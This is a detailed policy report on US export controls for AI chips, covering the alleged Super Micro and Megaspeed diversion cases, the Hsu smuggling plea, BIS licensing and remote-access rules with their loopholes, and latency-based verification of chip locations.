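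Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a separate figure for diversion. Most companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, and a rush to beat that deadline would explain why so much was diverted in those weeks, although prosecutors did not mention such a rush when they announced the charges.

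Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

### Replicas in the warehouse

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

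Prosecutors allege that a compliance auditor once skipped an audit. The auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, according to the indictment as quoted by the California broadcaster KION, and Sun supplied photographs and videos of the warehouse instead. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers.

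If the allegations are true, these audits were not independent. Company-1 controlled access and entertained the auditor, and a senior executive of the company that ordered the audits wanted the sales to continue.

The Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it by adding labels and serial numbers and packing them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

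Prosecutors have not disclosed whether the replicas fooled the officer or how BIS rated the check. The check took place about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China, too late to stop them. It may still have helped the prosecution, because staging a warehouse for a federal officer suggests intent rather than a paperwork mistake. In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March.

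An officer who only compared labels with a packing list would have found nothing wrong, but opening a server or asking the staff to switch one on would probably have exposed the problem. In the Malaysian example, where 8 of 64 servers were empty, opening 5 gave roughly an even chance of finding an empty one. If nine out of ten servers in a warehouse are replicas, opening two at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one replica. Opening a few servers is therefore much more likely to expose a wholesale fake than a partial theft.

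The boxes were also a warning sign, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for servers has little reason to leave them in storage. The alleged false leases would have resolved BIS's red flag about power and cooling on paper, but visiting the leased buildings would have been a better test than visiting the warehouse.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and controls, and said it was cooperating with the government, in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It put the two employees on leave and ended Sun's contract, and its independent directors later opened their own investigation. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, complained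 in November 2026 that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. The company disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to his defense (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea supports the government's account of the scheme but does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

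### Megaspeed, from inquiry to listing

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and an Nvidia partner. American investigators suspect that it diverted AI chips to China, which it denies. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of publishing a chronology of an open investigation. With the later events added, it runs as follows:

- 2024: The Commerce Department's monitoring for chip diversion picks up suspicious activity, and the department opens an investigation.
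- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials make an on-site end-use check and interview the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
- August 2025: Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed.
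- November 23, 2026: BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

Unlike most end-use checks, the one in June 2025 included local police as well as BIS agents. It was also well targeted, because investigators had been suspicious for a year and had just requested the manufacturer's sales records. The two departments have not disclosed what the agents found, how many chips they counted or how BIS rated the check.

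Megaspeed says it conducts lawful business, complies with US export controls and cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could help Megaspeed's case considerably if it matched the serial numbers in Nvidia's records with working chips in known buildings. Because Megaspeed is paying the lawyers, the census's value would also depend on whether they let someone else repeat the count.

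As with the Shanghai cloud company, a count of the chips wouldn't show who had rented them. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on November 15, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. She accused the department of leaving that route open and of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. BIS announced its rule on remote access the next day.

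Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the American investigation was continuing, while Singapore was "focusing on whether Megaspeed might have breached any Singapore laws". Investigators there had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Her release doesn't clear Megaspeed under American law, since breaking US export rules is not in itself an offense in Singapore. The police with powers in Singapore were therefore looking for different offenses from the ones that concern BIS.

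### Seventeen months

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after visiting it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing followed criticism from lawmakers and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain why it had taken so long.

BIS could probably have justified listing Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, unless the visit dispelled the suspicion. It did not need to wait for a conviction, because its stated ground for the listing was that Megaspeed and its affiliates posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. A public listing can alert suspects to a criminal investigation, which is a good reason to wait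 before a visit. It is a weak reason afterwards, because Megaspeed must have known that agents and police had interviewed its chief executive.

American policy toward China may explain more of the delay. BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and a Reuters report in The Korea Times says the government had held off listing the Chinese companies DeepSeek and CXMT. But BIS was still adding companies in the first four months after the visit and did not add Megaspeed then either. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation.

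The effect of the delay is unclear. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but a manufacturer's own list of barred customers doesn't bind distributors or other server makers, and the government has not disclosed whether Megaspeed obtained more chips from them.

The effect of the listing is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that BIS did not give the seven companies "Footnote 4", an Entity List designation that extends American controls to many more foreign-made goods. Because a Taiwanese factory makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors, he argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most advanced chips, because a separate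 foreign direct product rule already covers them wherever they are made. This reading fits the text of the rules better, and it means that BIS will presumably refuse Megaspeed a license it might have granted before the listing. McGuire's objection still holds for weaker foreign-made chips.

One of the six other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A listing is a trade restriction that BIS imposes based on its assessment of risk, and no court has ruled on the evidence against any of the seven.

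### Chips stopped before they left Texas

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Hsu bought the chips from a North Carolina supplier between October 2024 and May 2025 and falsely described them on shipping documents. Ganjei said that Hao Global was a shell company and that companies and people with ties to China had funded the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers.

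Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025. They seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and, according to Ganjei, kept another $100 million worth from going overseas. If both amounts are part of the $160 million, some of the chips had probably already left the country.

This was a much better result than the government has reported from the warehouse visit in the Super Micro case, where the servers had allegedly been gone for months. End-use checks would have been of little use against Hsu, because a filing that describes AI processors as "adapter modules" gives BIS's specialists no reason to pick it out. Bank transfers were a better clue, because a shell company with almost no assets had received tens of millions of dollars from abroad.

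The North Carolina supplier also had more direct contact with the scheme than any officer overseas. A domestic sale needs no export license, but a seller who knows that the buyer intends to smuggle the goods out of the country can still be liable. Under BIS's guidance, an order this large from a small, unknown company should have prompted questions about who would use the chips and where.

### Why prosecutions can't give a smuggling rate

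The joint statement on Megaspeed cites 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They include four people charged in Florida with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Three others allegedly sought chips from a California hardware company to send through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). A California complaint against two Chinese nationals alleges a route through Malaysia (Department of Justice, 2025). Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over Nvidia's B300 chips.

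These cases are good evidence of which routes smugglers use, and several of the routes run through countries for which BIS began to require licenses in November 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips get through, because they include only the smuggled chips that investigators found and prosecutors chose to charge. Suppose the cases cover $3 billion worth of chips. Total smuggling would be $6 billion if investigators catch half of it by value, and $60 billion if they catch a twentieth. The court papers don't show what share investigators catch.

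The total for known cases also depends heavily on a few large ones. Hsu's case and the Super Micro case together come to about $2.66 billion, of which Super Micro accounts for 94 percent. A total compiled the day before prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment would have been $2.5 billion lower, even though the amount of smuggling was the same.

A rise in prosecutions is just as hard to interpret, since it can mean more smuggling or more agents investigating it. Charges also come a year or more after the events, so those filed in 2026 mostly concern chips that moved in 2024 and 2025. Some of the sums include goods that agents stopped, such as much of Hsu's stock, or purchases that prosecutors have not yet shown went to China.

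### Estimates of the total

The Super Micro figures allow a rough estimate of scale. The servers that the Indian company Shreya sent to Russia cost about $270,000 each, and each could hold eight AI chips. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers with 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 9,300 servers with 74,000 chips. Newer chips cost more, and at double the price the totals fall to about 940 servers with 7,600 chips and 4,600 servers with 37,000 chips. When prosecutors announced the charges, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would fit $510 million at the higher price but is far too few for $2.5 billion.

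The best-known estimate of the whole trade was published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of the range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the median is very uncertain. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro, one network moved roughly 10,000 chips in a few weeks, so the bottom of the range is probably too low for 2025.

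Researchers can estimate chip smuggling from court cases, press reports and resellers' advertisements, but the weakest part of any such estimate is the assumption about how much of the trade these sources miss. Signs of 50,000 smuggled chips would imply a total of 100,000 if the sources capture half the trade, and 500,000 if they capture a tenth. Researchers can also compare the number of chips sold into a region with the capacity of its data centers, but sales figures often record the customer's billing address, and the chips may have gone elsewhere.

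Estimates also depend on what counts as smuggling. A Chinese company that rents a chip in a Malaysian data center gets much the same computing power as it would from one smuggled to Shanghai, but the rented chip shouldn't be counted as smuggled. Now that BIS may license H200 sales to China, estimating smuggling for 2026 and later will also require license records, which BIS mostly keeps confidential.

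Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company has also argued that building data centers with smuggled products makes little technical or economic sense, partly because Nvidia provides no service or support for them. The point about support is reasonable, and smuggled chips may do less work than the same number of legal ones. But buyers allegedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them in a few weeks, which suggests they considered the chips worth buying.

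Huang's claim about evidence looks weaker in hindsight. He made it the same month that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, and prosecutors now allege that servers containing Nvidia chips were entering China in large numbers at the time. He may not have known about either. Patel reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it can't see what happens to its hardware once it leaves authorized channels. If so, the company's lack of evidence is a poor reason to think that the trade is small. Nvidia could still help to narrow the range, because it knows how many chips it sold to each distributor and server maker, while outside researchers have to guess.

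## What sellers and data centers must verify themselves

In 2026 BIS shifted much more of the checking to sellers of AI chips. Under rules it issued in January and November, a company that wants to sell AI chips abroad often has to find out who will use them, and sometimes who its customer's customers are.

Assurance means that companies do the checking themselves and vouch for the results to the government. Laboratory certificates, lists of cloud customers and signed promises to keep military users out are all assurance, because the evidence comes from the parties to the sale or from someone they pay. An end-use check is an inspection, in which an official goes to look.

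BIS can demand assurance for every sale, while its officers verify less than 1 percent of the items that go to China and Hong Kong. But an officer who opens a server can discover that it is empty, whereas a false certificate does not reveal the deception when the government receives it. The government may later be able to use the signed statement against the signer.

### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 policy lets BIS consider some chip sales to China and Macau case by case. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts them at 15,832 and 20,919 TPP. The MI325X is within half a percent of the limit, so BIS probably drew the line to include it. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, far exceeds the limit. The chip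 must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the policy, so manufacturers can't design a new one to fit just under the limits.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It tests a sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

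Testing guards against a seller shipping a faster chip under the H200's name, which doesn't seem to be the main danger. But because a Taiwanese factory makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors, the requirement also brings the chips into the United States. The day before the policy took effect, the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in this performance range, exempting those for use in American data centers. Morgan Lewis notes that the president tied the tariff to his earlier announcement that the government would take 25 percent of H200 revenue from China. The tariff therefore probably applies to an H200 that stops at an American lab on its way from Taiwan to Shanghai.

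BIS also caps the total computing power of each chip model exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of what has gone to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the model's launch to the date of the application. If American customers have received 900,000 H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 450,000, or a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis describes the cap as reserving at least half of the supply for the American market, but it reserves at least two thirds.

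The cap is also looser than it looks because the American total for a model never falls, so China can take its whole allowance of an older chip after American buyers have moved on to a newer one. Smuggling through domestic buyers could even raise the allowance. A manufacturer that didn't know about the scheme would have taken the chips that Alan Hao Hsu's company bought for American sales.

The applicant must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons-program user will receive the chips or get remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't cover, unless BIS agrees.

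| What the applicant must show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Speed and memory within the limits | An independent American lab |
| Exports within the 50 percent cap | The seller's sales records |
| No delay to American orders | The seller's order book and production plans |
| No military or listed users | The seller's inquiries and the buyer's answers |
| Screening of remote users | The buyer's description of its own procedures |
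| Physical security at the site | The seller's description of the buyer's arrangements |

Only the speed test comes from an outsider. The evidence on who will use the chips, which an officer would most want to know, comes mostly from the buyer.

The paperwork still has some value because the applicant has to give BIS a list of intended cloud customers in China, Russia and six other places, including customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of them. If a military institute planned to rent from a Shanghai cloud company through a small software firm, the firm's name might be on that list before the chips left the United States. But BIS asks for the list with the application, and the January policy doesn't require the seller to update it when the customers change. Morgan Lewis suggests that sellers consider asking buyers for periodic certifications, which is sensible but voluntary.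 BIS could make updates a condition of a particular license.

It is much harder to establish how many H200s BIS has licensed since January, or how many have arrived. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 license applications a year, but the policy doesn't require it to publish approvals or deliveries, and it keeps most license records confidential. Even a full list of approvals could overstate deliveries, because a buyer with a licensed order may still cancel, or the Chinese government may discourage the purchase. The real number could be anywhere below the cap.

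### Buyers that BIS approves in advance

The Validated End-User program approves a company once instead of licensing each shipment. By 2025 its most important users in China were chip plants owned by South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC. When BIS ended their status at the end of that year, it called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, a complaint about fairness rather than diversion. BIS said it would license the plants' existing operations but not expansion or upgrades, and then gave the companies annual licenses for 2026.

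An annual license lets BIS ask every year what a plant has bought and where it put it. It also takes up BIS staff time on some of the less worrying goods the agency controls. Large chipmaking machines are hard to move in secret and need their manufacturers' engineers to keep them running. AI servers are easier to resell, so it is riskier to approve a server buyer once and trust it afterwards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version of the Validated End User program for AI chips going to data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license. The bureau reasoned that such chips could go to "highly trusted environments" abroad. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, applicants needed a credible plan or a track record on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Applicants, their parent companies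 and their subsidiaries also could not have ties to military or military-intelligence users. Data centers in China, Russia and the other D:5 countries could not qualify. The November 2026 rule abolished this version and left the general program in place.

The large Gulf deals rest on a similar idea, with approvals negotiated case by case. Exporting advanced chips to most of the Middle East requires a license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than 150 times the level at which the November 2026 rule begins to restrict rentals to Chinese companies.

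Buyers like these are easier to hold to their promises than a trading company in Bangkok because they are few and well known, their governments want the partnership, and they will need American approval for the next generation of chips. The department called the security requirements rigorous when it announced the approvals but didn't set them out in detail, so outsiders can't compare them with the published criteria for data centers or tell whether American officials may enter the buildings and see customer records. The US government was also promoting these deals, so it had its own reasons to accept the assurances.

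### The 12 million threshold

The November 2026 rule concerns chips that the restricted customer never receives. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* converts the threshold into hardware:

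| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The threshold is low for an AI data center. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. Four racks of current equipment would fit in a small room. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, fewer chips will be enough to reach it as chips get faster.

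BIS counts the total across linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if connected only by a network. It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers together. WilmerHale describes a limit on the combined access of all restricted companies at a site, so two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H200s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten describes a limit on what a single company receives and advises data centers to track computing power by customer group. Counting all restricted customers together is the more cautious approach.

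A separate control can apply well below 12 million TPP. BIS maintains that its October 2023 rules already require a license when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. If one Chinese company rented 300 of the 512 H200s in the hypothetical Malaysian example, the new threshold would not apply, but on BIS's reading the older control would.

### Records, silence and exemptions

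BIS expects a supplier's customer-screening records to cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers. This is broader than the license requirement, which depends on a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singapore company, that company may not count toward the 12 million, but the data center should still know about the investor. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and restructurings.

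A data center's failure to answer is a red flag that "presumptively provides" the supplier with knowledge, unless the supplier resolves it before shipping. BIS ordinarily has to point to facts that a supplier ignored, but here the missing answer is enough to presume knowledge, and the supplier has to rebut that presumption.

This matters most in places like Frankfurt, where an ordinary sale needs no license. In Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, most buyers of advanced chips need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews those applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. BIS can add other countries to this group. It also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

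Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license for the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, destination, product and quantity. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so an officer could use one to choose a site and count its chips, but would need the seller's packing list to match individual chips. American companies are still subject to the 12 million threshold.

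Commercial recommender systems are exempt. A data center may provide a Chinese retailer or social media company with any amount of computing power for software used only to rank or suggest products, services or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that writes product descriptions doesn't qualify, because it generates something new. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, since it directs operators that serve recommender systems to get a license after 90 days, and advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

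A customer can use the same H200s to rank products and to train a language model on the same day. To know how the customer is using the chips, the data center would have to monitor the customer's software or rely on what the customer says.

### A Malaysian data center with a Singaporean customer

Suppose a locally owned data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has 2,000 H200s. Since early 2026 it has rented 800 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The company's Singapore address makes no difference, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The 800 chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold. They are 40 percent of the data center's capacity, so the older control on main users doesn't apply.

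Because the arrangement began before the rule, the data center must get a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so at that pace the operator would have to apply by December 17. In late November the Malaysian trade ministry was still seeking clarification from Washington and had issued no official notice, although its minister told operators that the rule was already in force, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

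The operator could instead cut the rental to 750 chips, or about 11.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold and needs no license. The Chinese parent could then rent another 750 from a different data center in the same city. BIS would add the two rentals together only if the sites were linked. Training one large model across both sites would probably link them, but running finished models for separate groups of users would not. A Chinese company could therefore legally assemble a good deal of computing power from several providers if it didn't need the chips to work together.

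Instead of using its subsidiary, the parent could pay an independent Singaporean startup to rent the chips and train a model for it. The rule covers this arrangement because the computing power is "for" a Chinese company, even though the customer isn't one. But the startup's ownership records would show only Singaporeans, so the data center would have to ask what the startup was training and for whom, and judge whether the answer was true.

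In a colocation data center, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, said that these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centers. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers because it had never required operators to provide them. Malaysia now plans to make operators disclose how many controlled chips they have, and expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027.

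Several companies can stand between a supplier and the user of its chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. If that is right, a supplier that questioned only YTL would have reached only the building's owner, two steps away from the user. Under the November rule, the supplier would also need Speedmatrix's customer list.

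### Does the law cover a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip moves no item, which for years was BIS's reason for not regulating cloud computing. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate remote use of controlled goods. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the November rule unless the bill becomes law.

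BIS's best answer is that the rule regulates the chip, and the rental is a prohibited use of it. Other end-use controls work the same way. BIS can require a license for a machine tool that will make missile parts, even though cutting metal is not an export. This argument is persuasive for chips that haven't shipped yet, but less so for chips already installed in Johor, where the only new event is another customer logging in. BIS treats that as an in-country transfer because the end use has changed. The EAR define a transfer broadly enough for this, but a court might doubt that Congress meant the word to cover a chip that stays in the same rack under the same owner.

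BIS's claim that past rentals were violations is the hardest to defend. It encourages companies that rented chips mainly to Chinese customers after 2023 to disclose the violation voluntarily, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about these rentals "significant but contestable". BIS's May 2025 guidance also counts against them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes BIS warning that supplying a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS did not tell companies then that a rental to a majority Chinese user needed a license whatever its purpose.

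A company that discloses now may be admitting to something that was legal, but if it stays silent and BIS is right, it risks a heavier penalty. The 2018 act exempts BIS's rules from most ordinary judicial review, so the legal question may stay open until BIS penalizes a company that is willing to challenge the penalty.

### Who pays for the checking

BIS's estimates of the time compliance takes are implausibly low. For the January policy, it estimated that 100 more applications a year would add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to hire a laboratory, document American sales since the chip's launch, or collect a Chinese cloud company's customer list.

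The November rule extends the work of checking to many more companies. Katten advises data centers to screen their customers' owners, write audit and termination rights into contracts, and track computing power across sites. It advises lenders to add export controls to their checks on borrowers. A large cloud company can spread these costs over many data centers, but a local operator with one building can't, and it needs the checks because it has a few big Chinese tenants.

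Malaysia has a lot at stake because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift toward US-based customers and operators without Chinese links. The rule is meant to cause some of that shift. But it also requires a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers to get a license that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need, which is harder to justify as a way to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

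### Checkers with a stake in the answer

As with end-user certificates, almost everyone who supplies evidence under these rules gains if the sale goes ahead. The Super Micro indictment, for example, alleges the use of a "friendly" auditor and of false leases produced for the seller's own compliance staff.

A seller who accepts a bad certificate can still be liable. Morgan Lewis points to recent enforcement actions in which a customer's self-certification was not enough to overcome other red flags. That liability gives Nvidia or Dell good reason to be careful, but it has much less effect on a two-year-old cloud company in Singapore with few assets in the United States. BIS's main tool against such a company is the Entity List, and Megaspeed stayed off that list for 17 months after agents visited the company.

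BIS's January policy already requires a laboratory with no stake in the sale to measure how fast a chip runs, and BIS can disqualify that laboratory at any time. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring an auditor, on the same terms, to examine a data center's customer accounts and usage logs before the sale and every year afterward. The buyer would object to the cost and the intrusion, and the auditor could still miss a well-hidden front company. But unlike the data center's own accountant, the auditor would lose all its export business if BIS stopped trusting it, which would give it a reason to be careful.

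Certificates can also make an officer's visit more useful. An officer at a Shanghai cloud company could ask for the current customer accounts and compare them with the list the seller gave BIS. An unexplained account would be a better lead than anything learned by counting chips. The officer would still need the Chinese ministry's permission to visit.

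## Verifying a chip's location remotely

Location verification checks where a chip is without a visit, by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server. Signals travel at a known maximum speed, so a chip that answers quickly must be close to the server.

### Timing the reply

Most proposals rely on "landmarks", which are servers at known places that a trusted organization runs. A check has four steps:

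1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer put in its hardware, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the time the exchange took into a limit on the chip's distance.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so:

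farthest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 ms means the chip is within 500 km. It may be much closer, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a message that might travel 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. The paper also found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A slow reply is therefore only weak evidence that a chip is far away.

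### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a chip should be in a data center in Johor, just across the strait from a landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms, even over a straight cable. A reply from the southern coast of Hainan, a Chinese island province about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 ms.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Conclusion |
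|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen or Hainan |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | It is not in Shenzhen, but it could be in Hainan |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Johor, Hainan or Shenzhen |

A chip in Johor should normally reply within a few milliseconds. If the reply takes 30 ms because the local internet provider routes traffic indirectly, the delay neither confirms the chip's location nor shows that it was smuggled. Repeating the measurement helps, because congestion can only slow a reply down. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends keeping the fastest of about 20 replies and flagging a chip only if its replies stay slow for hours or days.

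A company that has moved the chip to Shenzhen can't hide the move by relaying messages through a computer in Johor, because the challenge still has to reach the chip and the signed reply has to come back, which takes at least 26 ms.

Radio and laser links can carry signals at up to about 300 km per millisecond, faster than fiber. A cautious government could assume that speed, which would cut the minimum round-trip time for Shenzhen to about 17 ms. The Johor chip would still pass easily. Chips farther from a landmark would often fail, and IAPS estimated from rough experiments that they might do so more than half the time. The government would then have to choose between investigating many honest owners and placing more landmarks.

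The check is also harder near borders. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is about 100 km from the Polish city of Gdansk. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out a chip being in Kaliningrad only if the chip replied in less than 1 ms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests additional evidence, such as other checks on the network, for chips near the borders of restricted countries.

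### How accurate the published tests are

Researchers can narrow the area by timing replies from several landmarks and finding where the circles overlap. They can also use typical delays, rather than the physical limit, to estimate the chip's distance. According to the unsigned design document, tests in Europe located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which allows for some dishonest landmarks, reports locations accurate to within 100 km for a large part of the area tested, mostly in the United States. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km for one method with excellent landmark coverage.

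These researchers tested ordinary computers on the internet. A prototype has also run on Nvidia's H100, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives no error figure for it. The prototype shows that an existing chip can sign a reply, but not how often the method would wrongly flag a chip in Johor or miss one in Hainan.

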